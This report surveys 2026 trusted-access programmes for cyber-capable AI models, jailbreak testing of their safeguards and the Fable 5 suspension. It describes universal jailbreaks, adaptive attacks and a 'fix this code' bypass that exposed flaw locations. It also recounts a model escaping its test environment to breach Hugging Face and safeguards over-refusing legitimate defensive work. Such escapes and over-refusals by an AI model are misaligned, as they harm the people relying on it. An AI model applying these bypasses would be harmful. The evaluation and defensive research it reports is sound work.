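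Glasswing is the most selective. Anthropic started it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and gave the same partners Mythos 5 in June. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the purpose was to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers got equally capable models or such models went on general sale. This makes sense only if the partners use that time well. It also favours the makers of widely used software, whose patches protect everyone who installs them, over organisations that can protect only themselves.

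OpenAI opened its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to far more people. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company was focusing less on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who uses them. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and it released a more permissive model for them, GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI also gave the model to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so they could test its hacking ability and safeguards.

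Individual applicants have to prove their identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a check of government identity documents, "know your customer" checks like those at banks, and other signals such as the state of the applicant's device. The company Persona verifies applicants, and OpenAI decides how much access to grant. The checks establish identity better than intent. A person with a clean record and a real passport can still misuse the model, though at greater risk than an anonymous user, because OpenAI knows their name.

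Both companies also give defenders a model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic reasons that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a user who can type anything can try to steer the model towards an attack. Since August, customers of its Claude Security product have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit.

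OpenAI has a partner programme with 16 security and consulting companies, including IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the partner keeps access to the model and does the work for its clients. Depending on the job, the safeguards include an agreed scope for the test, logs and human oversight. This suits a hospital or a water company with no specialists of its own, but is less useful to an independent researcher who wants to test an idea as soon as it occurs to them.

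### What Daybreak Blue allows

Daybreak became a two-tier programme on 10 August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends that most defenders start with the Blue tier for work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and responding to attacks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the tier's first model, Blue removed the outer filters but left the model's trained refusals in place.

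The Astra system card shows how large the effect is. One test was to produce proof-of-concept exploits, which help defenders decide what to fix first by showing which flaws an attacker could use. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On authorised red-teaming, meaning attacks that a system's owner has agreed to, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Sol's rates rose similarly, from 5% to 90% for exploits and from 8% to 66% for red-teaming. With Blue access, both models completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws.

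OpenAI chose and graded these tasks itself, and they are probably tidier than defenders' real work. But the differences are too large to be an artifact of the test. Astra will almost never help an ordinary customer check whether a flaw is exploitable, however good the reason, but it will nearly always help a vetted one.

Much of the more aggressive work is still blocked. On another set of OpenAI requests, which includes combining exploits, getting around login checks and gaining higher privileges on a machine, Astra with Blue access fully completed only 3.5%. Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, so removing the filters made almost no difference where the model itself had learned to refuse. According to OpenAI, Sol still declines to test a company's live systems, for example.

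A customer needs Daybreak Red for such work. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports that OpenAI will closely monitor and supervise the organisations that use Red. Red's model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of the same requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%. The 95% completion rate reflects willingness more than skill. On one demanding test of exploit development, Sol with Blue access outperformed GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limits.

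OpenAI was more cautious with Astra than with Sol. It started with a limited set of organisations and said it hoped to permit more advanced work as its checks on users improved. Its trusted-access programmes keep monitoring in place and do not permit the highest-risk kinds of help to anyone.

### If someone steals a vetted account

The Daybreak Blue figures also indicate what an attacker would gain by taking over a Blue account. The attacker could expect the model to complete most requests of the kind OpenAI tested, at least until somebody noticed, whereas an ordinary Astra account would provide very little help with exploits. The Blue account would also have a verified owner, probably a good record, and a history of normal activity that includes a lot of work that looks like hacking. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it planned for with Astra, along with vetted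 users who go beyond the work it approved.

Its main precaution is that, since 1 September, individual members have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a small device that holds a secret the user never types. A thief could steal a password with a fake login page, but not this secret, which is also very hard to copy. Members who do not comply keep their ChatGPT accounts but return to the standard level of access.

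This makes the most common kind of theft much harder. It does less against an intruder who has already taken control of the member's computer and waits for them to log in, and nothing against a member who has decided to help criminals. In those cases the developer has to notice a change in behaviour, which requires records. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that OpenAI may restrict some capabilities for customers whose agreements prevent it from seeing how they use the model. That seems right, even if it disappoints security companies with confidential clients, because the developer has more reason to watch accounts that have more freedom.

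Indirect access also limits the damage from a stolen login. Someone who stole a customer's login to Claude Security would get scans and suggested patches for that customer's code, and any unpatched flaws listed there could help them break in. But they could not use the login to direct Mythos against someone else.

### The defenders' complaint

Many defenders think the restrictions have hurt them more than they have hurt attackers. Bianco (2026) makes this case in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco. The penalty is the time defenders lose when safeguards designed for the general public block legitimate security work. If a model refuses to explain a piece of malware, an analyst has to analyze it by hand, perhaps while the intruder is still inside the network.

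His main example is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When the company asked its usual cloud-hosted model to help with the forensic investigation, the model refused. Hugging Face lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. It could switch because running such models is its business, but most organisations would have had no alternative ready.

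Bianco argues that attackers do not face this penalty, because they can choose a model that does not refuse. Defenders used to have a good reason to tolerate refusals, since the guarded models were much better than the alternatives. He thinks that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning while the guarded models have become stricter, so defenders now get less in return for accepting the restrictions. He advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to have another model ready.

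Bianco's employer, Cisco, had joined OpenAI's partner programme two weeks before the article appeared, so it was not shut out. But he also objects that a supplier decides what a defender's tools will do and may decide wrongly during an emergency. One incident cannot show how often that happens, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

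Researchers who tried Fable 5 in June gave more specific examples. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group: "It rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related." She said this included reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another experienced researcher, found that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the system had sent his routine incident response and basic forensics work to the weaker Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, relayed security expert Katie Moussouris's account of a test in which Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems. The testers got further by asking it to fix the code instead. Willison called it absurd to treat that second request as a jailbreak, because security flaws are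 the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

These are first impressions from a handful of people, none of whom measured how often tasks were blocked. They are still damaging, because Anthropic wanted to allow several of the blocked tasks. In its July explanation of the safeguards, Anthropic classed secure coding and incident response as benign. The critics were mostly describing a classifier that failed to follow Anthropic's policy, rather than a policy that was too strict.

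### The developers' reply

Anthropic expected the blocks to frustrate people and accepted that so it could offer the rest of the model's abilities to everyone. It plans to relax the limits on more dangerous work once it can restrict that work to people it has reason to trust, so the refusals are partly a temporary substitute for vetting.

Anthropic reports that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average, but this is a poor answer to security workers because the average doesn't show how often the safeguards interrupt them. If 4% of all sessions involved security work, and the safeguards interrupted every one of those and no others, the average would be only 4%, yet every defender would be right to complain. A trigger rate for security teams alone would be better evidence.

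The fallback to Opus 4.8 is a stronger point in Anthropic's favour, since Lee, unlike Hugging Face, still got an answer. The weaker model may be good enough to read logs or explain a familiar kind of malware, but perhaps not to analyse an unfamiliar attack on a complicated network.

Anthropic's safeguards became more disruptive for defenders before they became less so. At the end of June, Anthropic added a classifier in response to a reported jailbreak and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards.

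Anthropic attributes part of that improvement to its decision to let all users look for flaws in source code. Some of the interruptions therefore stopped because the company now permits the work, not because its classifier got better at recognising harmless requests. The effect on defenders is the same, but the change suggests that some of the earlier caution was unnecessary, or at least that Anthropic came to think the benefit of letting everyone search for flaws was worth the risk.

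OpenAI has relied more on vetting to reduce the disruption to defenders. It says it expanded trusted access because its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. But vetting may not help in an emergency, because a company that discovers an intruder on a Saturday night may never have heard of Daybreak, let alone passed its identity checks. Developers can sometimes make exceptions. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use of its models, together with Daybreak access and technical help. An ordinary business with a ransomware infection is unlikely to get such help, so its best protection is to apply before it needs access, or to hire a security company that already has it.

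Fable 5.1 still sends requests for penetration testing, exploit development and finding flaws in compiled programs to Anthropic's Opus models. Mythos 5.1 has looser limits, but at its launch Anthropic could offer it only to a set of US organisations while it discussed wider access with the American government. A hospital security team in Portugal that wanted to test its own network would then have had to use Opus or another company's model.

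## How well restrictions hold up in expert testing

Expert testers mostly look for universal jailbreaks, which work unchanged across many different prohibited requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that serious help with an intrusion takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would soon run out of time or money. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 missed 19.4% of a deliberately difficult set of hacking examples. If each miss were independent, an attack of ten such requests would have about one chance in 13 million of getting through unblocked. But a universal jailbreak that works on the first request will probably work on the other nine.

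### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI measures a safeguard by how long its specialists need to break it, a measure Davies (2025) called rough. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, he reported that the team had jailbroken every model it had tested. One model took about 10 minutes to break with an attack that was already public, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Davies did not say which kind of harm this comparison concerned.

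In another comparison, on a single model, his team needed about five hours to get answers to a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He gave no separate time for hacking. The developer had concentrated its safeguard work on biology, so the five hours show what a developer could achieve in 2025 in an area it prioritized.

Davies thought this targeted investment explained most of the improvement. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a test of difficult science questions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack, although some researchers had hoped that smarter models would simply recognise what an attacker was doing. Differences between companies were larger. AISI needed about 30 minutes to get past the restrictions on some providers' latest models and about five hours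 for others.

The time needed to break a safeguard also depends on who is attacking. Davies said that his team had developed more sophisticated attacks whenever the defenders made progress, so the team that took seven hours was better equipped than it would have been two years earlier. That makes the improvement in safeguards more impressive, but it also means that a safeguard that takes seven hours to break today may take less time next year.

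In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of work, The Decoder reported. The jailbreak drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including those in which the model worked as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

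AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of testing and fixing GPT-5.6's safeguards before the model launched on 9 July. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long agentic tasks that involved finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, but AISI reasonably expected that more testing would find similar ones.

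### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

AISI's times are hard to compare across companies because its methods and access change between tests. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison that used the same attacks on every model. The researchers started from 67 known jailbreak components, most of which they adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from components that tend to work in practice.

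They tested each combination on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The cyber requests covered subjects such as malware, stolen passwords and network intrusion. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers filtered them in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Try the combination on 8 requests, and continue if it works on at least 4.
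2. Try it on 24 different requests, and continue if it works on at least half.
3. Try it on the domain's full set of 72 requests. If it works on at least 75% of them, which means 54, count it as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

They also estimated what an attacker would pay in model fees to find one universal jailbreak by random search. They adjusted for near-duplicates, since ten variations on one idea expose fewer than ten separate weaknesses. For cyber, the table gives a lower figure for an attacker who screens each combination cheaply before testing it fully, and a higher figure for one who runs the full test every time.

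| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost, all domains | Cyber only, with screening | Cyber only, without screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 | $206 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 | $581 | about $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
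| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The counts include any combination that was universal in at least one domain, and the average cost is likewise the cost of succeeding in any one of the five. Finding a jailbreak for one chosen domain costs more, so both cyber figures exceed the average. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a spread of over a hundredfold between models. For cyber alone, the gap in the screened estimates is at least 69-fold for Grok 4.5 and at least 24-fold for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These gaps are still large enough to matter to an attacker who can choose between providers.

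All these costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they exclude the attacker's own time. An experienced attacker would spend less. Of the random combinations, 6.3% were universal against Grok 4.5 and 1.8% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 77% and 46% of those the red-teamer chose. Someone with the red-teamer's knowledge could expect to break either model in at least one domain within two or three tries.

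Testing with plain requests alone would have missed the problem. The researchers also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5 gave no harmful answers to any of the 72 cyber requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one. Yet Gemini was one of the two models that a universal cyber jailbreak could defeat for a few hundred dollars.

Filtering requests before they reach the model may be one reason. Anthropic's filters stopped all the plain cyber requests to Fable 5, and OpenAI's stopped between 81% and 94% of those to Sol, depending on the set. None were filtered for Gemini or Grok, so their protection against hackers seems to have rested mainly on the refusals learned in training. Most biological requests to Gemini and Grok were filtered, and biology was the only domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Filtering cannot be the whole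 explanation, though, because Sol's filters stopped few of the plain requests about explosives, and no combination was universal there either.

Newer models were not always safer. The red-teamer's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, including cyber, the number against Grok 4.5 was about the same or higher. This fits Davies's view that resistance comes from deliberate work on particular harms. Timm and colleagues similarly attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI.

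### What zero successes in 1,000 can show

Fable 5 and Sol had no universal jailbreaks among the 1,000 random combinations, but a sample without successes does not prove that none exist. The Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing the uncertainty in a proportion, gives an upper limit on how common they could be. With zero successes in *n* trials, the limit is *z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 1,000 trials this is:

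3.84 / (1,000 + 3.84) = 0.0038, or about 0.4%

So at most about 0.4% of the possible combinations are likely to be universal jailbreaks as FAR.AI defines them. The rates for Grok 4.5 (6.3%) and Gemini (1.8%) are both clearly above that, so the difference between the two pairs of models is not due to chance.

A limit of 0.38% still allows for 380,000 working combinations out of 100 million. If that many did work, an attacker choosing at random would need about 260 tries on average to find the one they need. The true number may well be zero, but this sample is too small to distinguish zero from several hundred thousand.

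The calculation applies only to combinations drawn at random from this pool, so it does not cover the 500 that were expert-guided. Those are still good evidence, because they were much more likely to work on the weaker models. Neither set provides evidence about attacks built from components outside the 67 or attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which the researchers left for a later edition.

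The definition of success also excludes some partial failures of the safeguards. A combination that worked on 70% of the cyber requests would not count as universal, though an attacker might find it very useful. When people checked a sample of the automated grading, they found that the graders had missed 5 of 44 successful cyber jailbreaks (11.4%) and had marked none of 92 failed attempts as successes. At that miss rate, a combination would have to work on about 85% of the cyber requests for the graders to score it at 75%.

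The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound that FAR.AI derived from a limited number of trials. If the pool contains a universal jailbreak at all, an attacker using the same search method would probably have to spend at least that much to find one, though spending that much would not guarantee success. The bound does not apply to an attacker with a better search method.

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in its test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but the model did badly when Anthropic tested it against a more persistent attacker.

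### Anthropic's tests of Fable 5

That attacker was an automated red-teamer that tried to get each model to complete short offensive tasks. It had 400 turns and could start again when the safeguards blocked it. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that the red-teamer succeeded in 56.6% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 5.4% against Fable 5.

This is roughly a tenfold improvement, but Anthropic says that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real hacking, and that some only required encrypting files on a remote server. It had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the production system on more complex and realistic tasks. The 5.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a determined criminal could complete an intrusion with Fable 5, but it does show that persistent attempts sometimes get past the safeguards when the task is short.

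Before the launch in June, Anthropic also invited outsiders to attack the safeguards, partly through bug bounties, which pay people for the weaknesses they report.

| Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
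| 10a Labs | 20 hours | Failed to obtain ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days | Exploited a Firefox flaw, against an earlier version of the safeguards; no universal jailbreak |
| AISI | About two days | A jailbreak for single questions, then for harmful actions over several steps; no complete long attack |

Two outside testing companies, 10a Labs and Trajectory Labs, attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with Fable's safeguards, so their results reflect the safeguards more than Fable itself. An unnamed partner tested the launch version of Fable 5 with 30 public jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of the partner's single requests for help with planning an attack, developing exploits or evading defences.

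The public bounty is less impressive than its size suggests. Its 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours average one every 36 seconds, so participants cannot have crafted most of them with much care. AISI's specialists took only a few hours to find a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. Skill evidently matters more than time spent, and a bounty may attract few people with AISI's experience. The bounty's two successes were on what Anthropic, quoted by SC Media, called "simpler, more dual-use tasks".

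AISI got further than anyone else on the launch version, but it did not finish. It stressed that these were interim results from a short testing window and that it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks, so it warned against using its times to rank Fable 5 against other models. For example, the times of "a few hours" for Fable 5 and "six hours" for GPT-5.5 don't show that GPT-5.5 was safer, because the six-hour jailbreak worked on everything in the test, while the one for Fable 5 at first worked only on single questions.

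Anthropic's stated goal is to make any remaining universal jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before attackers use them on a large scale, though it does not promise to eliminate them. The tests are encouraging by that standard, but they measure only the slowness and cost, not how quickly Anthropic would notice a successful attacker. Soon after the launch, an outside report of a bypass led Anthropic to train another classifier.

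### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI put more computing power into automated attacks than any outside tester is likely to have. Its search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used over 700,000 A100-hours, the equivalent of running one A100, a common AI chip, for about 80 years.

To judge the results, OpenAI applied its best jailbreak to CyberGym, a test of how well AI agents handle real software flaws. Each task can take hundreds of steps, so a jailbreak has to keep working throughout. The measurements separate the jailbreak's effect on the model from its effect on the filters:

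| Condition | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on, first campaign | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on, after repairs | 0% |

The first two rows show that jailbreaking reduced performance by only 0.6 percentage points. Earlier research had found that jailbreaks often made a model's answers worse, which limited what attackers gained by getting past the safeguards. AISI also saw little loss with its own jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which the penalty disappears as models improve.

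OpenAI found the jailbreak in the last row itself and then changed the safeguards to stop it, so the score of zero shows that the repair worked against that attack. The score is much weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle a jailbreak that OpenAI has not seen. Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the system for more than a month from 3 June, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

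OpenAI worked on Astra's own refusals as well as its filters. With the production filters off, Astra refused 91.5% of attacks in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of that gap comes from how OpenAI builds its fixed jailbreak tests. The prompts came from automated attackers that OpenAI had instructed to break earlier GPT models, so an older model was bound to do badly. Astra may also have merely learned to recognise the style of attack used in its training. To check this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, and refusal rates were still high.

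OpenAI ran a harder test with attackers that respond to the model's answers and change their approach over a conversation. The test gave the attacker several attempts and counted the model as successful only if every attempt failed, which is much closer to what a real attacker cares about. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, even though these attackers were unlike those used in its training.

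Before releasing Astra, OpenAI checked that it resisted the jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new rounds of automated attacks and outside red-teaming. OpenAI also has a team on call around the clock to investigate new reports. These measures are sensible for a company that expects people to keep finding jailbreaks.

### Why GPT-5.6 passed one test and failed another

As of July 2026, FAR.AI had tried 1,500 jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found none that was universal, while AISI had found universal jailbreaks every time it looked for them. Both results can be true because the tests differed in almost every respect.

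| Test | Attacker | What faced the attack | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | 1,500 fixed combinations | Public system, in chat | Working on 75% of a domain's requests | No universal jailbreak |
| AISI, as reported by OpenAI | Experts who adapt, with inside information | Safeguards under development | A jailbreak that carries over to many cyber requests, some in long agent tasks | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
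| OpenAI's automated search | Programs that adapt | Safeguards before and after repairs | Solving CyberGym tasks | 10.0%, then 0% |
| OpenAI's refusal test | Prepared cyber jailbreaks | Model without production filters | Obtaining harmful help | 41% succeeded |

The most important difference is probably whether the attack could adapt. FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance and discarded combinations that failed, while AISI's experts could learn from each failure and adjust their next attempt. Independent evidence from *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) supports this explanation. The study used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests of ten kinds. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted. The strongest of these succeeded against Opus 4.8 on more than a tenth of the requests.

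AISI also had information that a criminal would lack. OpenAI let it read the exact wording of the policy and the monitor's reasoning, and showed it in real time how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker sees that an answer was blocked but has to guess which layer blocked it and why. Finding the same jailbreak without this information would take longer, perhaps much longer. OpenAI could also close the attacker's account for sending suspicious requests, a risk that authorised testers presumably do not face.

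Inside information helps an attacker but is not always necessary. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and the accompanying research treats the target as a black box. AISI's results on GPT-5.6 are therefore better read as an early warning of what a skilled outsider could find with more time, and it would be unwise to dismiss them because AISI had inside information.

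Sol gave in to 41% of difficult jailbreaks when OpenAI tested it with the production filters off. Customers use the model and the filters together, which is how FAR.AI tested them. The low refusal rate still matters because it means that Sol's safety depended heavily on the filters, and that an attacker who got past them would often meet little resistance from the model.

Timing also affected the results. AISI attacked the safeguards while OpenAI was still developing them, and FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had addressed the jailbreaks reported by then. FAR.AI might have found more jailbreaks in June. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-5.5. AISI broke its safeguards in April, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks when it tested the model around the end of June. Either OpenAI's repairs had worked or FAR.AI's fixed attacks were too weak to reveal that they had failed.

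Finally, the testers used different standards for a successful jailbreak. FAR.AI scored written answers in a chat and did not check whether the instructions in them were technically correct, so a jailbreak that passed its test might be useless to a real intruder. AISI and OpenAI tested whether an agent could carry out long tasks, which is harder to achieve and more dangerous. But an agent can retry a step that fails, so a jailbreak too unreliable to meet FAR.AI's 75% threshold might still let the agent finish a task.

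Disagreements over what counts as a successful jailbreak also arise outside research. After Fable 5's release, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined the examples and replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of them, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Some of the answers it did produce might still count as successes under a definition that includes any answer the model was supposed to withhold. Anthropic looks for uplift, and its draft severity scale gives the lowest rating to any jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools.

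FAR.AI's result is more relevant to novices who copy methods from the internet, and it suggests that Sol and Fable 5 would have stopped most of them in July. A well-funded team that can spend weeks probing a model is more like AISI's testers, though it lacks their access. There is no recorded example of a model that withstood that kind of team.

Public testing has not kept up with the latest releases. AISI's red-team posts for October and November 2026 consist of one study of how people evaluate monitors, and they give no jailbreak times for newer models. Its December results for GPT-6.2 Astra came from tests with the cyber safeguards off, and SecureBio's assessment of that model's safeguards dealt with biology. The best public measurements of how long a hacker would need to get past a leading model's defences therefore still cover last summer's models.

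## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreaks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, and had switched it off for every customer by Friday night, after researchers at Amazon found a way past some of its safeguards and the US government imposed export controls. The model returned on 1 July with an extra classifier. Most of what outsiders know about the bypass comes from Anthropic and from one expert whom Anthropic asked to read Amazon's report, so the public knows much more about Anthropic's side of the dispute than the government's.

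### Three days from launch to shutdown

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, 11 June, to share its report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed sources. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose money from a shutdown. It may not have acted on its own initiative, since *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

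An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A company source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the model down and did not explain the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company received the formal order at 5:21 p.m. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

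The order was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Nolan reports that the US had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial model already in wide public use.

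The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that his letter did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying this followed an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented". In export control, diversion means a product reaching someone who is not supposed to have it. Fable 5 returned the next day, on 1 July.

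### What the bypass produced

The expert who read Amazon's report was Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. In a post that the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could learn from the fixes where the flaws were.

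Anthropic's account of the demonstration became somewhat less reassuring over time. On 12 June it said that the demonstration had identified a few minor flaws, all previously known. On 30 June, after two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic still described the results as routine defensive work, although exploit development is on its own list of work that Fable should block. It is therefore hard to argue that the safeguards worked as intended, even if a demonstration on a known flaw may be far from a usable weapon.

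### Why the two sides disagreed

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It reported that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also tried eight models on the exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them reproduced it. Kimi is the most important model for the argument because its developer cannot control downloaded copies, so blocking this work on Fable would not deny it to an attacker who can run Kimi.

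In *‘Fix this code’*, Kahn (2026) describes an open letter in which about 100 security professionals made a similar case. They wrote that Mythos-class models were very, but not uniquely, good at finding and exploiting flaws, and that withdrawing them hurt defenders. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised the letter, and Moussouris signed it.

White House adviser David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak of the guardrails that keep Fable's users from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, the same underlying model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he said that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. An official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable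 threat because none had passed the level that Mythos set.

Anthropic was describing what Fable had produced, while the government seems to have been worried about what else the same method might get from such a capable model. Amazon's samples could not show whether the bypass would also have exposed flaws that only Mythos can find, because the flaws Fable found in them were known or planted, and weaker models can find many of those too. Using the bypass on code with flaws that only Mythos can find would have been a better test. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but it does not describe such a test.

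On the published evidence, Anthropic still has the stronger case. It argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. Its repair took about two weeks, so the only quick remedy on 12 June was to withdraw the model, which Anthropic opposed. The government may have had evidence that it has not released. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, though Semafor could not establish why they thought so. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

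It is also unclear how many officials weighed the evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, though Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the decision.

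### The repair and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

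The 99% figure covers only the technique that Anthropic trained against, not new ways of disguising the same request. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been too pessimistic about a fix but right that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic acknowledged extra mistaken blocks during everyday coding but did not say how many.

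The repair also brings less benefit than it seems to, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and reproduce the exploit demonstration. An attacker with Amazon's samples might therefore get much the same help from the fallback model, unless that model's own safeguards blocked the requests. The repair does prevent attackers from using this technique to apply Fable's greater ability to harder code, which was the more serious worry.

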